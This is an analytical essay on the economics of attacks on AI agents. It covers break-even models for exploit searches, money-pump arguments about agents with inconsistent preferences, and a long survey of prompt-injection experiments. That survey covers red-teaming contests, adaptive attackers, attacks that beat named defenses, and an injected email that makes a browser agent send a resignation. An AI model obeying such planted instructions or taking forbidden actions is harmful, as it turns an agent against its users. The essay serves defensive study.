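Criminals may not bother to search for a new exploit while an old one still works. Allodi and colleagues call such attackers "work-averse." Developing a new exploit has a large fixed cost, so in their model an attacker puts it off until patching has reduced the income from the old one. Having a working exploit also raises the number of attempts needed to recover the cost of a search. Suppose a known trick already succeeds in 1% of attempts and earns 40 cents per attempt. A search that raises the success rate to 2% adds only 50 cents per attempt, so recovering its cost takes 200,000 attempts, compared with 111,000 for an attacker who had no working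 trick.

Allodi and colleagues tested their model on two million attack signatures recorded by the security company Symantec. As they had predicted, mass attackers mostly used flaws that were easy to exploit, tended to use only one per version of a program, and were slow to adopt new ones. Allodi and colleagues also cite earlier findings that about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities then listed in public databases accounted for the real risk of attack. The study is from 2021, so its attackers had no language models to write exploits. It still gives a reason to expect opportunistic attackers before optimized adversaries, while simple tricks still work on agents.

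Refunds reduce what the attacker keeps. If banks and merchants recover four-fifths of the stolen money, each success is worth $10 instead of $50, and breaking even takes 100 days. If they recover nine-tenths, the attacker never breaks even. Cryptocurrency transfers are usually final, so an agent that pays with cryptocurrency loses this protection.

Copies of the same model can also have different tools, instructions and permissions. If only one copy in ten can spend money without asking its user, the success rate in the example drops to 0.2%, and the attacker makes nothing. The attacker could look for the copies that don't have to ask, but would then face the problem of telling viable targets from the rest again.

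The trading experiment shows that such differences can matter a lot. On five stocks, false reports changed the agent's decision in 70% of trials when its instructions favored aggressive trading, and in 28% when its instructions were conservative. A report about one company changed decisions about another company's stock only 7% of the time. Switching models gave less protection. Wang and Saxena's strongest fake stories, presented as ordinary headlines, changed decisions in 46% to 72% of trials on each of four models from three companies.

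Developers can also deliberately introduce differences between agents. Herley mentions that operating systems load parts of a program at random places in memory so that attackers can't rely on the same addresses on every machine. Similarly, giving customers' agents different instructions, or using several models, might make one exploit harder to reuse. The results on four models suggest that this would stop only some attacks.

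### Attackers who don't need a profit

Herley limits the argument to attackers who want money. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) also concentrates on criminals, but it lists other motives for attacking computers. These include curiosity, which led to the Morris worm, an early program that spread itself across the internet, and ideology, which led to the defacement of the US Justice Department's website in 1996. Other attackers have wanted to disrupt a service, steal trade secrets or serve a government.

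These attackers often want only access or damage, so they don't need money mules and don't mind if a bank reverses the payment. A state that wanted to disrupt one company's purchasing agents might consider a single success well worth $100,000. Vandals and activists usually have less money, but they can use an exploit that somebody else has paid to find. The break-even formula can't predict what any of them will do. Their main economic limit is whether they can afford the search.

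### The falling cost of a search

AI models can now do much of the searching. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help and by routes its designers had not planted. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage, and its fastest run cost about $50. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

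These figures are for breaking into a computer network, so they don't show what it would cost to find a weakness in an AI shopping or trading agent. The conditions also favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. But the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, work that an attacker would otherwise have to pay skilled people to do.

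Criminals may not have to wait long for models without safeguards. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes an earlier AISI analysis of models that anyone can download and whose safeguards are easy to bypass. AISI found that these models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. It cautions that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

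Researchers who automate prompt injection, which does target agents, also report needing little money or computing power. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) estimates that training its attack system cost about $115 for the attacking model's time and $20 for other model use. *AutoPI* (2026) used 51 GPU-hours, or about $150 at an assumed $3 an hour, for a full run on AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for agents. In *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), one round of training with two consumer graphics cards took 7 minutes on one set of tests and 25 on another.

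These sums leave out the researchers' salaries, and the test agents could not close an attacker's account, so attacking a live product would probably cost more. *Agent Against Agent* notes that attack programs trained by reinforcement learning often work poorly on models they were not trained against, so an attacker might also have to pay again for each model.

Even if the search cost $1,000, several times these figures, the attacker in the example would recover the cost in about 1,100 attempts, which take less than three hours at 10,000 a day. Few developers could find and fix a flaw that fast. Attacking agents with few users would also become worthwhile. An attacker might never get 111,000 chances against an agent with 5,000 customers, but could easily get 1,100.

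Carlini and colleagues make the same argument about ordinary software. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one for a program with ten million, but not a thousand times less, so criminals have concentrated on popular programs. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to make less popular programs worth attacking.

Carlini and colleagues also expect criminals to get more from each victim. Herley counted researching a victim as work that an attacker has to repeat each time, but a language model can now do some of it. To test this, Carlini and colleagues had language models search half a million emails from the energy company Enron. One model found over 600 passwords, and more than 95% of the items it flagged were real. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were correct. Searching the whole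 collection cost $60 to $100 with the language models and $1.50 with the conventional tool, so the extra passwords would have to be worth the difference to a thief.

Some evidence suggests that criminals have been slow to benefit from AI. net.wars' *The Sutton effect* describes a study by Ben Collier, Jack Hughes and Daniel Thomas, presented at a 2026 workshop on security economics. The study found that AI coding tools had so far made little difference to the cybercrime business. It was about writing software, though, and criminals who write code faster still have to find victims and get the money out.

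Cheap search also helps an agent's owner, who can run it before the attacker does and fix the flaws it finds. Spending limits will matter more as searches get cheaper, because they work even against flaws the owner has missed. In the example, if a spending limit holds the thief to $5 per success, the average attempt makes no profit, even if the search was free.

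## Whether market competition exploits or protects inconsistent agents

An agent with inconsistent preferences seems to guarantee an attacker a profit, because it will agree to a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts one by one but that together lose it money. Some AI researchers and philosophers have concluded that competition would therefore punish inconsistency. Economists have found that competition often protects such agents instead, because rival traders undercut anyone who tries to profit from these trades. But economists have also built models in which firms keep exploiting customers' mistakes however many competitors they have.

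### The money-pump argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent with inconsistent preferences will accept some series of trades that leaves it with less than it began with.
2. Somebody in the market will find such a series and offer it.
3. So competition takes money from inconsistent agents until they become consistent or go broke.

A sensible-looking rule is enough to produce the inconsistency. Suppose an agent that buys laptops for a company compares two models at a time and prefers whichever is better on at least two of three criteria:

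| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A | B | C |
| Battery | B | C | A |
| Screen | C | A | B |

Suppose an agent prefers laptop A to B for its speed and screen, B to C for its speed and battery, and C to A for its battery and screen, so its preferences go in a circle. The agent has A and will pay up to $10 to swap a laptop for one it prefers. A trader who has B and C charges $5 a swap. The agent swaps A for C, then C for B, then B for A. It now has its original laptop and is $15 poorer, and the trader, who has B and C again, can start over. If each swap costs the trader $1 in shipping, the trader makes $12 a round.

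An agent can be money-pumped even if it is paid for some of the swaps. In a comment on the essay *There are no coherence theorems*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defines a money pump as any cycle of swaps in which the agent's net payment is more than zero. An agent that paid $10 for each of two swaps and demanded $12 to make the third would lose $8 a round.

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a shopping assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. Its owner now pays $6 a week for less than the first membership offered.

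An agent with a little memory could avoid the laptop pump by refusing to pay for anything it had already given up. *There are no coherence theorems* proposes a similar rule for agents that can't rank some of their options. Such an agent might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, even if the egg were worth a dollar less. It could then swap the egg for the album, and the album for an egg worth a dollar less. It can avoid this loss by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. The essay argues that this rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, as long as it knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead. The first premise is therefore most plausible for agents that have circular preferences and don't keep track of their trades.

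### Whether an exploiter will appear

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the AI researcher Omohundro (2009) asserts the second premise outright: "Adversaries have an incentive to find your irrationalities." He argues that economic competition pushes agents toward rational behavior, as natural selection pushes species. He concedes that this pressure removes only the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting, but he thinks an AI that can modify itself would also remove weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet.

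*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) claims that if a model's choices go in a circle, a trading partner can use this to drain its owner's money. The paper also found that models' preferences changed with how the options were presented. If a model would pay to switch each time, a seller who controlled the presentation could repeatedly take its owner's money using only two goods, presenting them one way to sell a swap and another way to sell the reverse.

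The philosopher Adam Bales disputes the premise in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), arguing that "there are no benefits to being immune to purely hypothetical exploitation." An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to supply the trades. If the preferences concern a rare mineral, for example, only someone with access to that mineral can exploit the agent. Shah mentions the same objection, that "there's no one to actually run the money pump on the agent."

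Bales also points out that company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce the same circle as the laptop rule, with three directors in place of the three criteria. Boards face fierce competition yet still vote this way, so either the pumps rarely happen or voting has benefits that outweigh them. The comparison may understate the risk to AI agents, because a board makes few decisions and its members would probably notice that they were buying the same thing again, while an agent could go around the circle hundreds of times in an afternoon. Bales allows that an adversary with access to an AI's source code might find exploits that nobody could find in a person.

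Grace lists competition as one of three pressures toward consistency, along with the agent's own wish to stop wasting resources and its developers' wish for a more capable product. But she says nobody knows how strong these pressures are, and notes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years.

Someone who wants an agent's money may also have easier ways to get it than exploiting inconsistent preferences. Bales observes that fraudsters usually rely on false information and investors on knowing more than the other side, and both methods work on agents with perfectly consistent preferences.

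### How rivals remove the exploiter's fee

If one exploiter appears, others may follow and compete with it. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, imagines someone who believes that eating an apple will save their life and would pay $10 million for one. In an ordinary market the mistake costs nothing, because sellers charge everyone the same competitive price. But the mistake becomes expensive if the buyer believes that only one farm's apples will work and the farmer knows it.

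In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove a general version of this for consumers whose preferences change over time. They show that in a competitive equilibrium, where prices balance supply and demand and everyone does what seems best to them at those prices, no consumer takes part in a series of trades that strictly reduces her endowment (the goods she starts with).

Laibson's lecture illustrates the theorem with a consumer called Naif, who starts with 3 units of goods for day 1, 2 for day 2 and 1 for day 3. If *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ are the amounts she consumes, her preferences on the first two days are

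*U*₁ = ln *c*₁ + ½(ln *c*₂ + ln *c*₃)

*U*₂ = ln *c*₂ + ½ ln *c*₃

On day 1 she gives days 2 and 3 equal weight, so she wants equal amounts for both. On day 2 she gives day 3 only half weight and wants to consume more at once. She doesn't foresee this change. A trader can therefore sell her an even split on day 1 and sell her the reverse on day 2:

| | One monopolist trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
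| Endowment | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the trade on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the trade on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The monopolist offers terms just good enough for Naif to accept. Naif ends up with less on each day, and the monopolist keeps about a third of a unit, or 5.6% of her endowment.

On day 1 the monopolist keeps 0.17 units. If a rival entered and offered 2.95, 1.48 and 1.48, it would win the trade and still keep 0.09, but another trader could then undercut it. The undercutting continues until traders exchange one unit for one unit and keep nothing. At that price Naif chooses 3, 1.5 and 1.5, and on day 2 she trades back to 3, 2 and 1 without losing anything. Each trade gives her as many units as she gives up, so she can't finish with less on every day.

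Laibson and Yariv show that inconsistent consumers in a competitive market would avoid trading themselves into poverty. This weakens a common argument, made by some economists, that the preferences that would lead to such losses must be rare because we rarely see the losses. An AI agent could likewise trade for years without loss and still have preferences that a monopolist could exploit.

### Limits of the theorem

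The theorem holds whatever consumers believe about their own future behavior. It requires their preferences to be time-separable, meaning that the satisfaction from one day's consumption doesn't depend on what they consume on other days. Habits and addictions violate this condition. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* identifies another class of changing preferences for which markets protect consumers. Consumers whose tastes change are generally open to a money pump unless their preferences meet a condition like these.

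The theorem also requires each day's preferences to be internally consistent, so it doesn't cover the laptop agent. Competition would still cut that agent's fee per swap from $5 to $1, the cost of shipping, and its loss per round from $15 to $3. But the agent would have no reason to stop swapping, and enough rounds would ruin it. Its money would go to shipping companies that weren't trying to exploit it.

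In an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that transaction costs make losses possible again, but only for consumers who are wrong about their own future behavior. Suppose that each trade costs Naif 0.05 units, even with traders competing. Each trade still looks worthwhile to her when she makes it, but she finishes with 2.95, 1.95 and 1, which is less than she started with on two days and no more on the third. A consumer who knew that she would reverse the first trade wouldn't pay for it. In Laibson's example, this knowledge protects her even from the monopolist, who can do no better than leave her with 3, 2 and 1.

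Avoiding a money pump is also a low standard. Laibson gives the example of a consumer who starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for days 1, 2 and 3, and trades in a competitive market to 3, 2 and 1. She still has six units in total, but she would have been better off not trading, judged by her preferences on any of the three days. On day 1 she would like to save more for day 3, but she knows she would spend the savings on day 2.

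### A weakness that only one trader knows

Laibson and Yariv's exception for monopolists suggests what would happen if only one trader knew about an agent's weakness, though they don't discuss that case. Rivals can undercut a trader's fee only if they can make the same offer. A trader who finds an odd bundle or form of words that makes an agent overpay is therefore, by inference, a monopolist in that offer until someone copies it or the developer fixes the agent. The profit from that period has to cover the cost of finding the weakness.

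Secrecy helps the trader much less when the pump uses ordinary goods. If the agent compares offers, a shop that ships laptop C in exchange for laptop A and $1 would win its business from the trader who charges $5, even if the shop knows nothing about the agent's circular preferences. Searching for such pumps would therefore rarely be profitable in a busy market, though it might be against an agent that deals with a single supplier or accepts the first acceptable offer.

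A rival can undercut a trader by giving an agent more in exchange, but competition can't protect the agent from theft in this way, because a thief gives nothing. If a hidden instruction makes an agent send money to a thief, and a second thief learns the trick, the agent may lose money twice. Competition between thieves can reduce what each of them earns without reducing what the victims lose.

### Firms that exploit mistakes despite competition

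The theorem covers customers' wrong beliefs about their own future behavior, but customers also misjudge prices and odds. Gabaix and Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* studies charges that some customers overlook, such as the price of printer ink. In the model, firms hide such charges even when competition is intense and advertising is free.

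Laibson explains this with a bank. In an invented example, an account costs $60 a year to run and carries $90 in hidden fees. Half the customers overlook the fees and pay them, while the other half avoid them through effort worth $20. Banks compete until they make no profit, so the advertised price falls to $60 − ½ × $90 = $15. Inattentive customers pay $105 in all, and careful ones pay only the $15 but still have to make the effort.

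Suppose a new bank charges $60 with no hidden fees and tells everybody about its rival's hidden fees. The cheapest option for a customer who learns about the fees is to stay with the rival and avoid them, which costs $35 in total. The new bank has paid to educate people who have no reason to switch. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing."

The curse depends on having enough inattentive customers. If *a* is their share, *f* the hidden fee and *e* the cost of avoiding it, careful customers stay only while *e* < *a* · *f*, which here requires *a* to be above 22%. AI agents that read the small print could push the share below 22% and make honest pricing profitable. If most agents missed the same fees, the share would rise instead.

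Banks in this example make no profit from the fees, because they pass the money on to customers through the low advertised price, but economists have identified a case in which they could keep some of it. If every customer overlooked the $90 in fees and cost the bank $60 to serve, competition would push the advertised price to −$30. But a bank that paid people $30 to open accounts would attract many who took the money and never used the account. If banks therefore can't set a price below zero, they keep $30 per customer despite having rivals. A bank with such profits could afford to search for more mistakes of the same kind.

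Paul Heidhues and Botond Kőszegi found a similar pattern in a model of credit contracts. Lenders compete by offering cheap loans with a demanding repayment schedule and large penalties for delay. Borrowers who overestimate their self-control expect to repay on time, so they borrow too much and end up paying the penalties. Lenders compete before borrowers sign, but afterward borrowers can delay only on the contract's terms.

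A chapter by the same two economists and Takeshi Murooka, in a volume from Sweden's competition authority, Konkurrensverket (2012), explains why competition can still limit the harm. Customers who are easy to exploit are valuable, so firms offer attractive terms to win them. In Gottlieb and Zhang's (2021) model, the harm from a bias toward the present disappears as contracts get longer, because the contract spreads consumption smoothly over every period except the last.

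Markets can also exploit agents that misjudge odds. In *Money Pumps in the Market*, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008) consider people who look at one earlier buyer of a lottery and buy it if that person did well. For example, a lottery that gains $1 in 95% of cases and loses $30 in the rest loses 55 cents on average, but 95% of the people who look at an earlier buyer will see a gain and buy. Rubinstein and Spiegler show that a market can exploit this rule through speculation in an asset with no intrinsic value. A shopping agent that trusted a single good review would follow much the same rule.

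Random errors can also keep prices above cost. In another model that Laibson describes, buyers misjudge each product's value by a random amount and choose whichever looks best. If the errors follow a bell curve, going from 10 sellers to a million reduces the markup by only about two-thirds. If they follow the logit distribution, extra sellers hardly reduce it. A language model that picks products by sampling from its scores makes errors of this second kind, so its owner might overpay even in a market with many sellers.

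There is field evidence that sellers can profit from such mistakes. Laibson cites an experiment that varied the shipping charge across 80 eBay auctions. The average sale brought in $7.54 with free shipping and $10.14, including shipping, with a $3.99 charge, so bidders hadn't fully allowed for the charge.

None of these models requires an optimized adversary, since a firm can make everybody the same offer and wait for mistakes. Some firms do target groups of customers. Laibson also cites a study of credit card mailings, which found that issuers sent less educated customers offers with low introductory rates and much higher late fees. This targeting is much less specific than searching for ways to exploit one customer.

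### Losses without an exploiter

An agent can also lose its money when nobody is trying to exploit it. In what economists call market selection, traders with poor forecasts gradually lose wealth to traders with better ones. Alvaro Sandroni worked out conditions under which this happens, as did Lawrence Blume and David Easley.

A trader can take money from a less accurate one without knowing that the other is making a mistake. Suppose two traders start with $1,000 each and bet everything they have on every flip of a fair coin. Each divides the money between heads and tails according to how likely they think each is, and the bets on the correct side share the pot in proportion to their size. The accurate trader thinks heads has a 50% chance, and the inaccurate trader thinks 60%. Heads multiplies the ratio of the inaccurate trader's wealth to the accurate trader's by 1.2, and tails multiplies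 it by 0.8, so one of each multiplies it by 0.96. If half the flips are heads, the inaccurate trader has about $230 of the $2,000 after 100 flips and about $33 after 200.

Market selection doesn't always favor the more accurate trader, because it also rewards saving. If the accurate trader spent 3% of their wealth after every flip and the inaccurate one spent nothing, the inaccurate trader would eventually own almost everything. Market selection can also fail if traders can't bet on what they disagree about. And when every trader is wrong, it favors whoever is least wrong, so a trader who survives may still be a poor forecaster.

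An AI agent's money usually comes from its owner, so losses may not force it out of the market. A company may keep topping up a purchasing agent's account for years if the losses look like ordinary expenses.

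## Experiments with attackers optimized against language-model agents

An attacker can try to control an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, rather than by offering it a deal that exploits its preferences. This is called prompt injection. Researchers have measured how often it works with different amounts of effort, from reusing an old attack to training a program that invents new ones. An agent that resists nearly every reused attack can still fail often against an attacker who searches for new ones.

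### How prompt injection works

Suppose a shopper asks an agent to summarize the reviews of a toaster, and one review asks any AI system reading the page to end its answer with a poem about ducks. If the summary ends with the poem, the injection has worked. That request is harmless, but an agent that can also send email or make payments might carry out a harmful one.

The attack is possible because a language model receives its developer's instructions, its user's request and the web page as one long text. Developers train models to obey the instructions and the request, and to treat the page as information. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that models still can't reliably tell which text to obey and which to treat as information. The agent can't refuse to read suspicious pages either, because it needs the reviews to do its job.

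Injections planted in outside material are called indirect, or "agent hijacking," a term used by NIST, the US standards agency. In a direct attack, the attacker talks to the agent, as when a customer tries to persuade a shop's chatbot to give an undeserved refund. Indirect attacks matter more to most owners of agents because any stranger who can post a review or send an email can attempt one.

### Recycled attacks and human attackers

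The simplest attack reuses a published prompt injection. Early tests of agents, including AgentDojo, took this approach, using a fixed list of injections that never changed in response to the target. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that such attacks had stopped working on the newest models by mid-2025.

People who could watch the agent and try again did much better. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models in 44 invented scenarios. In one scenario, participants had to get a shopping agent to buy a gun even though it had information that its user was 14.

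More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, about 3.4% of the total, and participants broke every agent in every scenario. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions with an agent, and indirect attacks in 27.1%. When the goal was to make the agent take a forbidden action, the session rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones.

The organizers then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, most models broke their rules in nearly all scenarios. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the contest, so anyone who had the collection could have attacked them without searching for new attacks.

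*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, harder contest held by Gray Swan. The contest allowed only indirect attacks, and in nearly every scenario an attack counted only if the agent's final answer gave the user no sign that anything had gone wrong. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. They succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. In 24 of 37 scenarios, no attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded.

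The 0.5% success rate understates the danger because it includes the many failed experiments participants made while searching for attacks. When the organizers reran successful attacks on the same models they had originally worked against, those against the Claude and GPT models worked at least half the time. The thief in the earlier break-even example could profit at a success rate of only 2%. Successes also kept growing roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants weren't running out of attacks to find.

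Participants could see the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. An outsider usually has to guess both, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the participants' success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks.

Attacks that had beaten the most robust model transferred best to other models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. The cyclic adversary in Go transferred far less well. Searching for attacks against the most robust model may be a reasonable strategy for an attacker who wants one exploit that works on many agents.

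Some attacks worked in new situations with little rewriting. One template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation, worked with minor changes in 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios and on nine models.

### Fifteen rounds instead of one

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) used language models, rather than contest participants, to decide how to respond to an agent's replies. In each of 21 scenarios, an attacking model had up to 15 rounds to make a target break a rule, for example by revealing a password or accepting a forged review score for a scientific paper. After every round, the attacker saw the target's answer and learned whether the attack had succeeded. The target remembered nothing from earlier rounds, as if the attacker had opened a new session each time.

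Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, with 315 contests against each target:

| Target | Broken in the first round | Broken within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The share of broken targets was still rising when the contests ended. More tries would raise it even without feedback, so Jain and colleagues ran a separate comparison on three scenarios. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the target's answers won 13 of 36 contests, while one that also had 15 tries but couldn't see these won none. The difference came from clear feedback, one of the six conditions that helped the Go attackers.

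Across three scenarios, the attacker won 31 of 54 contests when the target could not see the earlier rounds, but only 17 when it could. An attacker can avoid this disadvantage by opening new sessions, unless the agent's operator links the attempts.

Jain and colleagues also added a paragraph telling the target to trust its original instructions over later additions that contradicted them. This cut the attacker's wins from 110 of 270 contests to 70. It stopped every attack in two scenarios that relied on forged authority, but made no difference in the password scenario, where the target gave the secret away while trying to explain something else.

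Winning sequences of inputs worked 67% of the time when they were replayed against the same target, and 12% of the time against the other two models. Most of the successes against other models came from replaying inputs that had beaten GPT-5.4 against Gemini. The targets in this benchmark only wrote text and had no tools to misuse, and most pairs of models had only five runs per scenario, so the results are better evidence for the effect of feedback than for how safe each model is.

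### Attacks built to beat a particular defense

Developers also surround models with defenses, and an attacker who knows about a defense can search for a way past it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did this to 12 published defenses. Their attacks all repeat the same loop: propose some texts, score how well each one works, keep the best, and use them to propose more. They ran the loop in four ways:

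- Gradient-based attacks use the model's weights to calculate which changes in wording would help. The researchers found these unreliable, because a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable effect.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks, rewarding it when they work.
- Search keeps a population of attacks and has a language model rewrite the more successful ones, somewhat like breeding.
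- Human attackers do the proposing and scoring themselves. More than 500 people took part in an online contest.

Two of the defenses protect against jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its developer's rules, and both failed at least 96% of the time. The other ten protect against prompt injection:

| Defense | How it works | Kind of attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
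| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Search | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Search | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on sample attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on sample attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate model | Search | Over 90% |
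| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate model | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret task | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed every time |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for the same actions | Search | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defense |

The defenses had looked far better against fixed attacks. AgentDojo's standard injections had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against Meta-SecAlign. For most of the 12 defenses, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero.

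Many of the winning texts weren't obviously hostile. A common approach was to present the attacker's task as a routine step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Prompt Sandwiching reminds the agent of the user's request, which doesn't help if the agent treats the attacker's task as part of that request. Screening models also had trouble with such texts because the texts resemble ordinary office messages.

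On a selection of defenses and scenarios, the human attackers collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. So in late 2025, attackers who had skilled people still had an advantage over those who had only a search program.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defense could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and their search against the screening models used each screener's confidence score, which showed how close a failed attempt had come to succeeding. An attacker who could see only that an attempt had failed would need longer. The researchers also acknowledge that screening blocks some unsophisticated attacks, which may be most of the attacks an agent faces.

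### The attacker OpenAI trained

In December 2025, OpenAI described an attacker it had built to find weaknesses in its own product, the agent in its Atlas web browser, which can click and type on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the attacker is a language model that the company trained by reinforcement learning. It works in a loop:

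1. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across the injection during a task.
3. The attacker receives a full record of what the agent did, including its private reasoning.
4. The attacker revises the injection and tries again, several times, before settling on a final version.

Training then reinforces whatever led to successful attacks. Most earlier automated attacks had produced a particular phrase or a single unwanted action, whereas OpenAI's attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. In the company's demonstration, the attacker plants an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and sends the user's resignation to the CEO instead. OpenAI also found attack strategies that neither its human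 testers nor outside reports had identified.

The company then trained the agent against these attacks, focusing on those that still worked, and sent the new version to all Atlas users. It also used records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the agent. The post gives no attack success rates from before or after these changes, so it doesn't show how much safer the agent became. OpenAI thinks prompt injection, like fraud against people, will probably never be fully solved.

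This attacker knew more about its target than the Go adversary, which could see which moves KataGo preferred but not why it preferred them. An attacker that can read an agent's private reasoning can learn why an attack failed and what to change. For instance, it might learn that the agent noticed an email was suspicious.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how much it helps an attacker to see the target's reasoning. They gave one attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash, up to 150 tries per scenario with the target's reasoning either visible or hidden. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the attacker succeeded in 8% of scenarios with the reasoning visible and in none with it hidden. Against another copy of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the rates were 39% and 27%, and against two older models the difference was only two percentage points. Developers who hide their models' reasoning therefore deny attackers useful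 information, at least when the model is hard to attack.

An attacker outside OpenAI could still subscribe to Atlas, send injections to their own inbox and watch what the agent does. They would be practicing on the real target, but every attempt would pass through OpenAI's servers, and the company could suspend the account. OpenAI also looks for outside attacks and can add the techniques it sees to its own training. Attackers can avoid both problems by practicing on a private copy of an open-weight model, as the Go researchers did with KataGo.

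### What the newest models withstand

By late 2026, attacks reused from human contests had become much less effective. Kurakin and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, in which less than 1% of attacks from the Gray Swan contest succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then used a stronger search for attacks against Gemini 4 Argon and six other models.

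Sixteen AI agents worked on each attack in eight teams of two. Each team started with a different strategy, kept shared notes and could look up the best attacks that other teams had found. Every agent had 20 tries, for a total of 320. The attackers received partial credit for near misses, such as getting the target to use the right tool with the wrong details, so they could tell when they were getting closer.

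The 100 scenarios had harmless goals. In one, an agent was booking a tutoring session, and the injection had to make it record someone's blood pressure and heart rate. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded with the target's reasoning hidden:

| Target | Success within 150 tries | Success within 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
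| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash are among the easiest models to hijack, even though they do well on ordinary tests of ability, so being capable evidently doesn't make a model resistant. Their weights are also open, which makes them the easiest models for attackers to practice on in private.

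The attacker's ability mattered as much as the target's. None of the three Flash models succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario within 150 tries, so a developer who tested only with those attackers would have reported a perfect score. As an attacker, Gemini 4 Argon was quicker than the Flash models to concentrate on promising strategies, and better at making the unwanted action look like a necessary part of the user's task. Among the attackers tested, those better at exploiting software flaws were mostly better at prompt injection too, so progress in hacking may carry over to attacks on agents.

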